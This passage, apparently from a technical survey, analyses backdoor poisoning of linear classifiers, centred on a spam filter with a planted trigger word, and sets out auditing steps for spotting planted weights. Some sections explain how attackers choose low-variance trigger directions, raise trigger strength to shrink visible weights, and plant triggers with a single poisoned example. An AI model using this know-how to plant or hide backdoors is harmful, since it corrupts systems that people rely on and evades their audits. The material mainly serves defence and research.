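where q is the permitted probability of failure and γ is the margin of the true classifier, measured as a distance. A random trigger of length 1 has a component of length about √(s/d) inside the subspace that clean data use. With s = 500 and d = 50,000, that is about 0.1. If this component is shorter than the margin, adding the trigger does not change any clean input's true label, and the rest of the trigger lies in unused directions. The result suits images better than email, because a random direction changes every feature by a fraction and a spammer cannot write a fraction of a word.

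At the other extreme, capacity is zero for halfspaces (here, linear classifiers with b = 0) when the clean data fill a convex body, meaning that every small ball inside the body has a positive probability of containing clean inputs. Any linear classifier that differs from the true one has a tilted boundary, and the wedge between the two boundaries contains some clean inputs. The attacker therefore cannot change the weights in a way that alters the classifier without misclassifying those inputs.

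This protection depends on the classifier being linear. Manoj and Blum also consider classifiers on the interval from 0 to 1 that can switch class up to d times, when the true labels switch only s times. The capacity is then at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, even though clean data cover the whole interval. A linear classifier can switch only once along any line, but these classifiers can make extra switches around isolated points, which have probability zero.

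Manoj's doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), claims only that capacity determines vulnerability within "our framework and threat model". The definition of capacity counts only classifiers that agree with the true labels on clean inputs with probability 1, and the framework counts an attack as successful only if some available classifier fits the clean and poisoned training data without error. A capacity of zero therefore does not rule out a backdoor that slightly lowers clean accuracy, such as the weight of −6 on "zindrel", which causes the classifier to mislabel some of the few spam emails that already contain the word.

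The bell-shaped clusters that Seddik and Seddik study illustrate the same gap. The clusters extend in every direction, so there is no spare capacity: any real change to a linear classifier reclassifies some clean inputs. Suppose the clean classifier is 93.3% accurate, and the attacker poisons 1% of one class with a trigger 20 clean standard deviations in size, unrelated to the difference between the classes. By their equations, the attack success rate rises from about 7% to 83%, while clean accuracy falls to 93.2%. Capacity shows only whether an attack can leave all clean predictions unchanged, whereas M/τ gives the least disturbance the attack must cause.

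Spare capacity does not guarantee a successful attack on every learner either. Manoj and Blum consider a learner that looks for a w of length at most 1/γ that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, where γ is the largest margin achievable on clean data. A trigger no longer than γ can move the score by at most 1, though a longer one can move it further. A poisoned example needs a shift of at least 2, from −1 or below to 1 or above. With enough poisoned examples, the learner therefore cannot fit the whole training set when the trigger is no longer than γ, which is a warning if the trainer expected a perfect fit.

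### The most effective direction

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* derives a theorem about variance from its result on the density of clean data. If clean data vary in every direction, the most effective trigger of a given length lies in the direction in which they vary least. This direction minimizes both the model's error on clean inputs and how often it fails to give the attacker's label on triggered inputs.

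The theorem assumes that both classes are bell-shaped with the same covariance, that the attacker adds the same shift to a fixed share of the training data, and that the learner's error shrinks as a power of the number of examples n. It also assumes that the learner fits poisoned data as well as clean data. This last condition is hard for a linear classifier to meet, because it may be unable to separate the poisoned examples while still classifying the clean ones correctly. A flexible learner can treat the poisoned cluster separately, so the theorem is not specifically about linear models. Flynn and colleagues find the same direction for linear models with squared loss, provided the trigger hardly overlaps with the difference between the classes.

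The theorem also requires the trigger's squared length to grow in proportion to ln n, so going from a thousand examples to a million requires a trigger about 1.4 times as long. The trigger must grow because clean and poisoned inputs overlap in the tails of the bell curves. As n grows, a model trained on clean data becomes more accurate, and the overlap must shrink at least as fast as that model's error for the poisoned model to improve at the same rate. Where clean data have no variance, there is no overlap, so the trigger can be arbitrarily short.

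A simulation in the same paper agrees with the theorem but does not isolate the effect of variance. It uses two classes in two dimensions, with a variance of 3 along the line between their centres and 0.5 across it. The researchers poisoned 20% of 100 training examples, tried triggers at five angles and trained a model that averages the labels of nearby examples. The trigger across the line worked best. This could be because variance is lowest in that direction, or because that trigger is the only one of the five that does not move inputs towards or away from the other class.

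For linear classifiers, Seddik and Seddik's formula separates the two. It applies to triggers unrelated to the difference between the classes, and when the poison fraction is small, success depends only on

poison fraction × δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

The second factor is the same squared size as in the covariance inequality. In the example with word and letter counts, the variance is 0.01 along the direction in which the counts move apart and 1.99 along the direction in which they move together. If both directions meet the formula's condition, a trigger of the same ordinary length needs about 1/199 as much poison in the low-variance direction as in the high-variance one. The formula contradicts the paper's own commentary that an attacker needs less poison in high-variance directions.

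In their image experiments, Seddik and Seddik simulated a stealthy attacker by placing the trigger along the direction in which clean data vary most. According to the formula, this direction requires the most poisoned data, but it also makes a trigger of a given length hardest to distinguish from ordinary variation. A trigger in a low-variance direction needs less poisoned data, but it puts inputs more standard deviations away from clean data.

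## How much weight training puts on a rare feature, with and without poisoned data

For a linear model trained with a penalty on large weights, an auditor can calculate how large the weight on a rare feature could be without poisoned data. At the end of training, each weight satisfies an equation that involves only the examples containing its feature.

### The limit on an honest weight

In logistic regression, the loss on an email is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Let the model's error on an email be the true value, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, minus the predicted probability of spam. A small increase in a word's weight lowers the loss on each email that contains the word by the increase times the error. Other emails keep the same loss. The penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² goes up by the increase times λ times the weight. At the minimum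 the two effects cancel, which is what it means for the gradient to be zero, so

weight = (1/λ) × (sum of the errors on emails that contain the word) / n.

An error always lies strictly between −1 and 1, because logistic regression never predicts a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If a share p of the training emails contain the word, the sum has pn terms, and therefore

|weight| < p/λ.

Suppose the company trained its filter with λ = 0.0001. "Zindrel" occurs in 0.0002 of the emails, so its weight must lie strictly between −2 and 2, and a weight of −6 proves that someone edited the model or that the vendor misdescribed the training. This limit holds even if the labels are wrong, so 20 poisoned emails could not have produced −6 either. That weight would require more than 60 emails that contain the word and are labeled "not spam", because only such emails push its weight below zero.

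Most weights learned from unpoisoned data stay far below the limit. A filter that already recognises an email as legitimate makes almost no error on it, so the email has little effect on the weights of its words. The table shows the weight that training gives a word when every email containing it is labelled "not spam" and the other weights stay fixed. Without the word, the ordinary legitimate emails would score −4.5 and the mislabelled spam 4.5.

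| Emails containing the word | Limit p/λ | Weight from ordinary legitimate mail | Weight from spam labelled "not spam" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | −0.01 | −0.97 |
| 20 | 2 | −0.02 | −1.87 |
| 60 | 6 | −0.06 | −3.89 |
| 330 | 33 | −0.28 | −6.00 |

At first, each mislabelled spam email changes the weight by close to the limit, because the filter is almost completely wrong about it. As the weight becomes more negative, the errors shrink and each further email changes it less.

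### When the limit changes

An auditor has to know how the trainer defined λ, because the limit depends on it. Peinemann and colleagues multiply the sum of the losses, rather than their average, by a constant C, which is equivalent to λ = 1/(Cn). The limit is then C times the number of emails that contain the word. With C = 1, as in their experiments, a word that appears in 20 emails can have a weight of up to 20 in either direction, so a weight of −6 no longer proves an edit. Their classifier minimises the hinge loss, which is zero for examples that score at least 1 on the correct side and rises in a straight line below that. Its slope is never steeper than 1, so the same limit applies, except that a weight can reach it exactly.

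For features that are not 0 or 1, the feature's average absolute value takes the place of p. Software often divides each feature by its standard deviation before training, which gives "zindrel" a value of about 71 in the emails that contain it. Converted back to the original 0-or-1 feature, the limit on the weight is then about 1/λ, or 10,000, however rare the word is, so the penalty no longer protects against large weights on rare words.

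Flynn and colleagues use a limit that does not depend on frequency. The trained model must do at least as well on the training objective as a model whose weights are all zero, so the length of w is at most √(2L(0)/λ), where L(0) is the loss on an example with a score of zero. For logistic regression with λ = 0.0001, this limit is about 118. It does not help with "zindrel", but for a word in half of all emails it is much tighter than p/λ, which is 5,000.

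The p/λ limit also applies to combinations of features. It allows "Hong" and "Kong" to each have a weight of several hundred, but only the 0.02% of emails that contain one word without the other can make the two weights differ. Honest training with λ = 0.0001 therefore keeps the difference below 2, while the attacker's edit changed it by 12. The rescaled counts of words and letters differ slightly in nearly every email, so the corresponding limit is above 1,000, which is too high to rule out anything of interest.

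### Penalties that set weights to zero

A trainer who wants a sparse model usually adds λ‖w‖₁, which is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, to the average loss. As a weight moves away from zero, this penalty grows at a constant rate λ, however small the weight is. Moving a word's weight away from zero can reduce the average loss at a rate of less than p, because only a share p of the emails contain the word and each error is smaller than 1. If p is at or below λ, the penalty always grows faster than the average loss falls, so the word's weight is exactly zero.

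With λ = 0.0001, every word that occurs in ten or fewer of the 100,000 emails gets zero weight. If training reached the exact minimum, even a tiny weight on such a word is evidence of an edit. With the squared penalty, a word in ten emails could have a weight of almost 1.

Above this threshold, the absolute-value penalty restricts weights less than the squared penalty does. Training increases a weight's size until the average error on the emails containing the word falls to λ/p. For 20 mislabelled spam emails that would otherwise score 4.5, this happens at a weight of −4.5, compared with −1.87 under the squared penalty. For 60 such emails, the weight is −6.1, compared with −3.9. If the word appeared in ordinary legitimate emails scoring −4.5 instead, about 910 in 100,000 emails would have to contain it before it got any weight.

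### Directions absent from the training data

The equation for a single weight, applied to all features together, says that

w = (1/λ) × (sum of each training input times its error) / n.

With the squared penalty, the trained weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs, which means they lie in the span of those inputs. Peinemann and colleagues derive the same form for the hinge loss.

If no training input has a component in some direction, neither does w. A word that never occurs in the training mail therefore gets a weight of zero. The same rule applies to the filter that counts capital letters, small letters and all letters. Honest training on all-English mail makes the third weight equal to the sum of the first two. The attacker's edit breaks that equality by 18 points, which an auditor can see without any emails. Adding an Arabic letter may still change the honest filter's score,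 because it raises only the third count, and that change is only partly in the unused direction.

The argument assumes that training reached the minimum. In practice, training usually takes small steps, each of which adds a combination of training inputs to the current weights. These additions never change the part of the starting weights that lies outside the span. Only the penalty slowly shrinks that part. With a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, each step multiplies it by 0.99999, so 90% of it remains after 10,000 steps. If someone else supplied the starting weights and the weight on "zindrel" was −6, it would still be about −5.4 after those steps, even if the word never occurred in the training data.

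The limit p/λ still holds when training stops early if the weights start at zero and each step uses the whole training set. The weights are then in the span after every step. After 10,000 steps in the same example, a word that appears in 20 emails cannot have a weight larger than 0.19. Without a penalty, the weights still stay in the span but have no fixed limit, so the weight of a word that occurs only in legitimate mail can keep getting more negative as training continues.

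### The clean rate as the yardstick

The limit p/λ still holds when the training set contains poison, but p then includes the attacker's emails. If an attacker wrote all 20 emails containing "zindrel", the word's weight of −1.87 is within the limit of 2 calculated from the training set, even though its weight would be zero without those emails.

The auditor therefore needs to estimate p from a large enough sample of data that the attacker could not tamper with. If a word is missing from a clean sample of N emails, its true rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. A sample of 10,000 emails is therefore consistent with a rate as high as 0.0003 and an honest weight of nearly 3. The auditor could rule out an honest weight of −1.87 only if the word were absent from about 16,000 clean emails.

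### Stronger triggers and smaller weights

If the filter counts words instead of recording only whether each one appears, an attacker can also choose the strength of the trigger by repeating "zindrel" in the mislabelled emails. One copy in each of the 20 emails gives a weight of −1.87, and two copies give −2.17. After that the weight shrinks, to −0.77 with ten copies and −0.21 with fifty. Training pushes the scores of the mislabelled emails well below zero, and with fifty copies in each, a small weight is enough. A spammer who then writes the word fifty times still lowers the score by 10.7 points, but a single copy has almost no effect.

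Flynn and colleagues analyse this trade-off for triggers in any direction. They fix the trigger's strength when the attack is used, since in practice something like the size of a sticker on a stop sign limits it, and vary its strength α in the training data. Clean data in their model form two bell-shaped clusters, centred on μ and −μ, with the same covariance Σ. As described earlier, the poisoning shifts examples from the second cluster by αv, where v has length 1, and the poison fraction is φ. The number of features d and the number of examples n grow in a fixed ratio. The trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, even after allowing for correlations between features.

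For squared loss, the weight along the trigger then approaches

w·v = φGα(1 + 2(1 − φ)H) / [1 + H + φGα²(1 + (1 − φ)H)],

where G = ρvᵀ(λI + ρΣ)⁻¹v and H = ρμᵀ(λI + ρΣ)⁻¹μ. I is the identity matrix, and ρ is a correction for limited data that lies between 0 and 1, is close to 1 when examples far outnumber features, and does not depend on α. G is large when both λ and the clean variance along the trigger are small. H is the same quantity for the direction that separates the classes.

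The numerator grows with α and the denominator with α². The weight therefore rises from zero, peaks where

α² = (1 + H) / [φG(1 + (1 − φ)H)],

and then declines roughly as 1/α. When α is large, α times the weight settles at a value between 1 and 2. This is the distance training has to move a poisoned example, from its original negative score to the target of 1.

One of Flynn and colleagues' simulated data sets has 300 features, 5,000 examples, λ = 0.5 and 20% poison. If the clean variance along the trigger is 0.2, the formula predicts that the weight peaks at 0.32 at a strength of about 2.0, then falls to 0.15 at a strength of 8. If the variance is 1.8, the predicted peak is 0.18, at a strength of 3.5. They fitted models to simulated data at a strength of 4, and the weights agreed with the formula.

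The formula also explains why the trigger direction with the least clean variance does the most damage. The weight always increases with G, and along a principal direction of Σ with variance s², G equals ρ/(λ + ρs²), which grows as s² shrinks. The penalty limits this advantage, so once s² is well below λ, choosing a direction with even less variance barely helps the attacker.

More poison doesn't always produce a larger weight. Increasing φ increases w·v when the trigger is weak, but reduces it when the trigger is strong enough. The extra false labels make the model less sure about the attacked class in general, so the poisoned examples start closer to their target.

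Logistic loss has no such simple formula, but Flynn and colleagues prove that the weight still peaks at a finite strength and then declines at least as fast as (log α)/α, up to a constant factor. The loss has almost no slope for examples the model already classifies confidently, so strongly marked poisoned examples stop influencing the weights.

One experiment used logistic regression to classify photographs of aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. The training set had 9,600 images with 3,072 features each, and 5% of the data was poisoned. The trigger was a two-by-two-pixel patch in one corner. Its strength in training took 20 values from 0 to 1.5, while its strength in testing stayed at 0.5. As training strength increased, the attack's success rose and then fell, as the theory predicts. Artificial data with the same means and covariance gave very similar curves,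 and ResNet-18, a neural network with 18 layers, showed the same pattern.

A stronger trigger in the training data therefore does not necessarily leave a larger weight for an inspector to find. If the attacker can use only a weak trigger later, the smaller weight also weakens the attack. If the attacker can use the trigger at its training strength, its effect on the score keeps growing with α even as the weight shrinks.

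### Random weight from limited data

Even without poison, some of the weight in a trained model is noise, because a finite training set never represents the clean data exactly. Flynn and colleagues split the variance of clean scores into a part due to the difference between the classes, a part due to the trigger, and a noise floor that grows with d/n. In the CIFAR-10 example, where d/n is 0.32, the difference between the classes accounts for 79.9% of the variance and the noise floor for 19.7%.

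The paper's figures for the trigger are inconsistent. It gives the trigger a variance of 0.003 and a share of 0.46%, but 0.003 is 0.05% of a total of about 6. The percentage is probably correct, because the percentages add up to 100 and a trigger variance of about 0.028 would reproduce all of them. By either figure, the trigger accounts for less than half a percent of the variance of clean scores, so ordinary tests do not reveal it. The poison fraction is also inconsistent, given as 5% in the caption and 10% in the appendix.

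Clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger because of the noise floor. Poisoned examples with a weak trigger reduce the weight along the direction that separates the classes more than those with a strong trigger do. This lowers accuracy because the useful part of the score shrinks while the random part remains. If there were no noise, the smaller weight would do no harm, since shrinking all scores by the same factor leaves their signs unchanged.

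An inspector has to tell the trace apart from this same noise. With a training set of size n, the noise's standard deviation in any one direction is proportional to 1/√n. A fainter trace therefore takes a larger training set to distinguish from chance, even if the inspector knows which direction to check.

### What regularisation does to the trace

Rarity lowers a feature's weight only when training includes a penalty. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) calculate the weight that least squares without a penalty gives to one added feature. It is the sum of the feature times the model's current errors, divided by the sum of squares of the part of the feature that the other features cannot predict. For a word unrelated to all other words, this is the average error on the emails that contain it, so twenty emails lead to the same weight as 20,000 with the same average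 error. Adding the squared penalty multiplies that weight by p/(p + λ), which is two thirds for "zindrel" at λ = 0.0001 and one third for a word in five emails.

Granziol and Flynn then study ridge regression, which is least squares with a squared penalty, on data where the clean labels have nothing to do with the inputs. Honest training has nothing to learn, so its weight in any fixed direction tends to zero. After poisoning, the model has weight along the trigger. With almost no penalty and more examples than features, they give its size as

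2αφ / (1 + α²φ).

This seems to be twice the correct value. With a strong trigger, it would give poisoned inputs an average score of 2, although their label is 1. When the two classes have the same mean, the later formula from Flynn and colleagues gives half this value. The factor of two does not affect the conclusion that the weight increases with the poison fraction and decreases with λ. The poison fraction has by far the larger effect.

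A backdoor can succeed more often even when the trigger's weight is smaller. Granziol and Flynn find that a stronger penalty on the weights tends to raise the attack success rate when about 1% of the training examples are poisoned and the ratio of features to examples matches that of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The penalty shrinks weights most in directions where the training data vary little. The poisoned examples add variance along the trigger, so the random weights elsewhere shrink faster than the trigger's weight. A triggered input's average score therefore falls, but its score also varies less randomly around that average.

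Cinà and colleagues offer a way to measure such effects for a particular model. They gradually raise the importance of the poisoned examples in the training loss from 0 to 1 and record how quickly the loss on triggered inputs falls. They call this rate the backdoor learning slope and use it to compare training settings, including different values of λ.

In a test on all ten MNIST digits, Granziol and Flynn put a small cross in the corner of 10% of the images that did not show a zero and labelled them as zeros. A linear classifier trained on these images was 87.75% accurate, compared with 88.24% for one trained on clean data. When the cross was added to images that both classifiers had labelled correctly, the poisoned classifier labelled 79.8% of them as zeros. The cross was clearly visible in the input direction along which the loss curves most sharply.

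For squared loss and a linear model, this curvature is the matrix wwᵀ, so it contains the same information as the weights. Along the trigger v it equals (w·v)², so halving the weight on the trigger reduces the curvature to a quarter. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, proves that the curvature also grows with the square of the attack's effect in kernel ridge regression, which fits a linear model to transformed inputs. But if the transformation is nonlinear, the curvature can vanish while the attack still works.

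### A single poisoned example

The theorem of Peinemann and colleagues takes the trade-off between strength and weight to its extreme. It applies to a linear classifier with no constant term, trained with hinge loss and a squared penalty. No clean input is longer than R, and the poisoned example again points in a random direction. Let c be a number larger than the cosine of the angle between this direction and any clean training input, ignoring signs. In a space with many dimensions a small c is enough with high probability, because random directions are nearly perpendicular to most others. If the length r of the poisoned example satisfies

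r > ½[ncR + √(n²c²R² + 4/C)],

the trained model gives the example a score of at least 1.

The proof is by contradiction. If the model scores the poisoned example below 1, moving the weights in the poisoned direction reduces that example's contribution to the objective by an amount proportional to Cr². The same move increases the clean examples' contribution by at most CncRr, where n is the number of clean examples, and the penalty by less than 1. Once r passes the bound, the reduction is larger than these increases combined, so the model cannot be at the minimum.

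This guarantee requires a very long poisoned example. For 1,000 training images with 784 pixels each, c must be about 0.14 for 95% confidence, and the poisoned example must be more than 140 times as long as the longest clean image. The bound assumes the worst case, in which all clean examples counteract the poison. In real data, their effects largely cancel.

If clean data never use the poisoned direction, r only has to exceed 1/√C. In the company's filter, this threshold equals √(λn), or about 3.2. A word recorded only as absent or present cannot reach it, because its value is at most 1. If the word occurs in one email out of 100,000, its weight is at most 0.1 when λ = 0.0001. With this much regularisation, a single email can plant a working trigger only if it can give some feature a value well above 1.

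Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on seven data sets, using linear models and small neural networks. In classification, one poisoned example made the models assign every triggered test input to the attacker's class, and accuracy on clean data fell modestly at most. The poisoned examples could be much shorter than the theorem requires. On Spambase, a set of emails described by word counts and similar features, neither the poisoned example nor the trigger was longer than the longest clean input. In another test, they added a feature that was zero in all clean data and poisoned only that feature. The clean and poisoned linear models gave identical predictions, to two decimal places, on 100 test inputs.

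A random direction spreads the small weight of 1/r over all the features. An example 140 times as long as any clean image would leave very little to find in the weights. The example would be easy to spot in the training set, although Peinemann and colleagues do not study detection.

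## Telling a planted weight from an honest one

An auditor can use these limits to inspect the company's spam filter in five steps. The steps differ in how much the auditor has to know about clean mail and the vendor's training recipe.

### An inspection in five steps

The auditor starts by plotting each word's weight against its activation rate in trusted mail, separately for spam and legitimate mail. If the filter comes from logistic regression with a squared penalty, rare words should have weights close to zero and common words should have a wider range of weights. "Zindrel" has a weight of −6 and never occurs in the trusted mail, so it stands out at the left edge of both plots.

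The auditor then compares each weight with its honest limit, p/λ. Checking 50,000 words takes more clean mail than checking one, because with 95% confidence limits, up to 2,500 of the estimated rates could be too low by chance. To keep the risk of any such error at 5%, the auditor has to assume that a word missing from N emails could have a rate as high as 13.8/N, instead of 3/N. Ruling out an honest weight of −6 then takes 23,000 clean emails instead of 5,000. Most honest weights are far below their limits, so a smaller sample would cause fewer false alarms than these figures suggest.

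The limit holds only for certain training methods, and the naive Bayes filter that Lowd and Meek trained on Hotmail messages has no such limit. Its weights formed sharp spikes, which came from words that appeared a few times and only in one kind of mail. With their smoothing constant of 0.1 and classes of equal size, a word found in ten legitimate emails and no spam gets a weight of ln(0.1/10.1), or about −4.6 before any rescaling. On the auditor's plot, such honest words would look much like "zindrel".

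Plots of single words also miss combinations such as "Hong" and "Kong". To find them, the auditor looks for words that other words predict well and checks whether the differences between their weights exceed the honest limit. For larger groups of words, the auditor can calculate the principal directions of Σ, which are uncorrelated combinations of features, and plot the weight along each direction against the standard deviation of clean mail in that direction. A large vocabulary has thousands of directions with almost the same low variance, which a sample cannot separate reliably, so the auditor should also check the total weight across each group of such directions.

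Next, the auditor sets the suspect weights to zero and runs labelled, trusted mail through the filter again. Removing a weight that helps with real mail causes errors, but removing the weight on "zindrel" changes nothing. The auditor has to remove all the weights in a planted combination together. If the auditor removes only the −6 on "Kong", the +6 on "Hong" remains, and nearly 5% of all emails gain six points. Many legitimate emails would then go to the spam folder, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the planted weight is necessary.

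The last step is to retrain the filter and compare the weights. With a squared penalty, logistic regression has a single best set of weights, so retraining on the vendor's data with the vendor's training procedure should reproduce the model almost exactly. A clear difference means the weights were edited, but this check misses poisoned data, because retraining on it would produce the same backdoor. To find poison, the auditor has to retrain on trusted data. Some weights will then differ by chance, so the auditor can train on several random halves of the trusted data to measure how much each weight normally varies.

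Cinà and colleagues compare a clean and a poisoned model using two overall measures: the length of the weight vector, and ν = ½(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two models' weight vectors. ν is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. These measures can miss a one-word trigger. If the honest weights have a length of 20, planting −6 on a word that previously had no weight gives a ν of only 0.02. The auditor should therefore compare the weights one by one.

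Retraining does not require the auditor to guess what the trigger looks like. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) contrasts retraining with Neural Cleanse, a test for neural networks that assumes triggers are small. But the auditor's training recipe has to match the vendor's. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a weight-based test for language models flagged two of six clean models because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms.

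| Step | Clean data? | Training recipe? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot weights against activation rates | yes | no | triggers made of common words |
| Compare weights with p/λ | yes | yes | planted weights below the limit |
| Check low-variance combinations | yes | only to calculate limits | directions that the clean sample covers poorly |
| Switch off suspect weights | yes, with labels | no | the difference between a planted word and an honest one too rare to be in the sample |
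| Retrain and compare | yes, with labels | yes | differences no larger than chance, and poison in the "trusted" data |

### Honest weight on rare features

The main objection to this procedure is that honest models also need large weights on rare features. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) describes Drebin, a linear detector of Android malware that explains each verdict by listing the app's features with the largest weights. The explanation for one malicious app includes a connection to a suspicious web address. Few other apps are likely to contain that address, but a good detector should still give it a large weight. This weight counts towards malware, so it cannot help malware get through, though someone could exploit it to get a harmless app blocked.

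Honest weights can also help spammers. Suppose the company supplies clinics, and 330 of its 100,000 training emails are genuine orders for the drug methotrexate. These orders read so much like pharmacy spam that they would score 4.5 without the drug's name. If the other weights stay fixed, training gives "methotrexate" a weight of −6, and the orders reach the inbox. An attacker who gets 330 scams containing "zindrel" into the training set labeled "not spam" gives that word exactly the same weight, so a spammer could use either word to lower an email's score. The weights match because training uses only the features, the labels and the model's errors, which are the same in both cases.

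An auditor can use trusted mail to tell the two words apart. A sample of 10,000 emails should contain about 33 orders for methotrexate, and all of them go to the spam folder if the auditor sets that word's weight to zero. The sample contains no "zindrel". But a drug that a clinic orders once a year would probably be missing from the sample too, so the auditor would see no use for its weight either, though that weight would be smaller.

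Reese and colleagues suspected that natural weaknesses of this kind explain some false alarms in neural networks. They hypothesized that a detector's false positive rate rises with the number of natural vulnerabilities in clean models.

### The argument that detection needs assumptions

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues generalise this objection in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers and borrow methods from robust statistics. Those methods have guarantees only because they assume something about the clean data, such as a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, and Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without one, a trigger is just another feature of the data.

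They give two examples using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Every poisoned picture was a plausible photograph with a correct label, so it is unclear why a detector should flag it. In the second, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of a fish was enough to make a model answer "tennis ball".

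"Methotrexate" corresponds to the tennis ball. The hats would correspond to harmless emails that an attacker sends the company, which contain an unusual word and otherwise look like spam. The label "not spam" would be correct for these emails.

Khaddaj and colleagues then list what existing defences assume. Some assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the network, others that the trigger is small, and others that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. A fourth group assumes that a model can be accurate using only features that occur in more examples than an attacker could poison. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this last assumption unrealistic, because many features that matter for accuracy occur in only a few examples. An auditor who treats all weight on rare words as suspicious makes a similar assumption.

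The five steps can still help, because the argument applies only to an auditor who knows nothing about clean data, and a sample of trusted mail provides activation rates and Σ. An auditor who has only the weights can't reach a verdict unless a weight exceeds the limit implied by the vendor's own recipe.

### The strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set. They define strength by how much a model learns from one more example. Let g(k) be the average output, on examples with a certain feature, of models whose training data include exactly k other examples with that feature. The output here is the margin in favour of the example's label. The strength at k is

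s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" assumes that the trigger is the strongest, by some minimum gap, of all features that occur in the same number of examples. It argues that if another feature were stronger, that feature would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

For the spam filter, the strength follows from the equation for a single weight. The first scam that contains "zindrel" and is labeled "not spam" gives the word a weight of about −0.1. The first ordinary legitimate email with a new word gives that word a weight of only about −0.001. The trigger's weight is therefore about ninety times as strong as an ordinary word's. But strength can't distinguish "zindrel" from "methotrexate", because the two have the same strength at every k.

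Neural networks have no such equation, so Khaddaj and colleagues estimated strength by training 100,000 small networks for each experiment, each on a random subset of CIFAR-10, usually half of it. They fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output on an image from the list of images in its training set. They then searched for groups of images that most improve the predictions on one another, using an approximate method because finding the best group exactly is NP-hard. Finally, they removed the 10% of images with the highest scores and retrained.

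Eight experiments used poison fractions between 1.5% and 10%. Without a defence, the networks classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly. After the removal, they classified between 83% and 85% correctly, almost the same as for clean images. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Where the poison fraction was 1.5%, at least 85% of the removed images were clean. The method ranks images, so it would also pick out a top 10% in an unpoisoned data set. An earlier defence, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better in six experiments and worse in two, in one by 13 points.

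One experiment with 5% poison initially violated the assumption. The networks learned the trigger so thoroughly from half of the poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on random subsets of 30% instead, and they removed 20% of the images in this case. The spam filter behaves similarly. Between 60 and 330 mislabelled emails, each extra email changes the weight on "zindrel" by only about 0.008 on average, less than a tenth of the first email's effect.

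### Existence, origin and importance

An auditor must ask separately whether a working trigger exists, whether someone planted it, and whether it matters. The auditor can tell whether a trigger exists from the weights and the changes an attacker can make. Establishing that someone planted it takes trusted data, the training recipe or other evidence of how the model was made. Whether the trigger matters depends on who could discover it, how much spam it would let through and what would be lost by removing it.

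Knowing whether a weight was planted doesn't always settle whether to delete it. "Methotrexate" is a trigger that nobody planted, and it becomes a problem as soon as spammers notice it, but deleting its weight would block the clinics' orders. Deleting the weight on "zindrel" does no harm, so the company can delete it without knowing where it came from. The origin matters more for deciding whether to trust the vendor's other weights.

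### Malware detectors with half a million features

Finding a trigger in a model is weak evidence that someone planted it. *Adversarial Patterns* (2022) trained an ordinary linear support vector machine on 12,000 benign and 550 malicious apps from the Drebin dataset. Nobody had poisoned the data, yet adding 12 features to apps halved the classifier's accuracy.

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, planted a backdoor in the same kind of classifier. Their data had 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign apps, with more than 545,000 binary features. They added a 30-feature trigger to benign apps and kept the correct labels. The trigger used only permissions and hardware components, which an app can declare without changing how it works. With 2% of the training set poisoned, the classifier detected only 42.9% of malware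 that carried the trigger. Its accuracy on clean apps fell by no more than 0.03%, and its false positive rate changed by less than 0.08%.

Severi and colleagues searched the training data for the poison and did not inspect the weights. Under the M/(kB) bound, the weights of a 30-feature trigger need to average only a thirtieth of the shift they cause. An auditor who found a strong 30-feature trigger would still need a clean model for comparison, since 12 features were enough to make a clean model misclassify.

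Their search used Isolation Forest, an algorithm that picks out data points that are easy to separate from the rest. Using all the features, it found none of the poisoned Android apps. It did better on Windows programs, where the model consisted of decision trees and the search covered only the 32 most important features. It found all 6,000 poisoned files with a simple trigger, but wrongly removed more than 11,000 clean files, about 4% of the clean files. When the trigger was designed to blend in, it found 204 of the 6,000 and wrongly removed 8,927 clean files.

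### Regularisation and the visibility of a backdoor

Cinà and colleagues measured how the penalty affects backdoors in linear support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge classifiers. For each pair of image classes they used 1,500 training and 500 test images, poisoned 10% of the training set and tried ten penalty strengths spanning at least six orders of magnitude. Stronger penalties made the classifiers learn the backdoor more slowly. At some settings, accuracy on clean images was high while the trigger mostly failed. Doubling the side length of the trigger patch reduced the number of such settings.

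One sentence in the paper states that, for linear classifiers, these favourable settings occur when regularisation is weak. This is probably a slip, because it contradicts the paper's learning curves and its advice to regularise as much as possible.

The advice also seems to conflict with Granziol and Flynn, who found that a stronger penalty tends to help the attack. They derived this for about 1% poison and data with nothing honest to learn, but report that it agrees with results on CIFAR-10, which has real classes. Cinà and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 and included 1% poison in some tests, so neither the data nor the amount of poison clearly explains the disagreement. The best penalty for preventing a backdoor therefore remains unclear, but a stronger one helps an inspector in either case because it lowers the honest limit p/λ.

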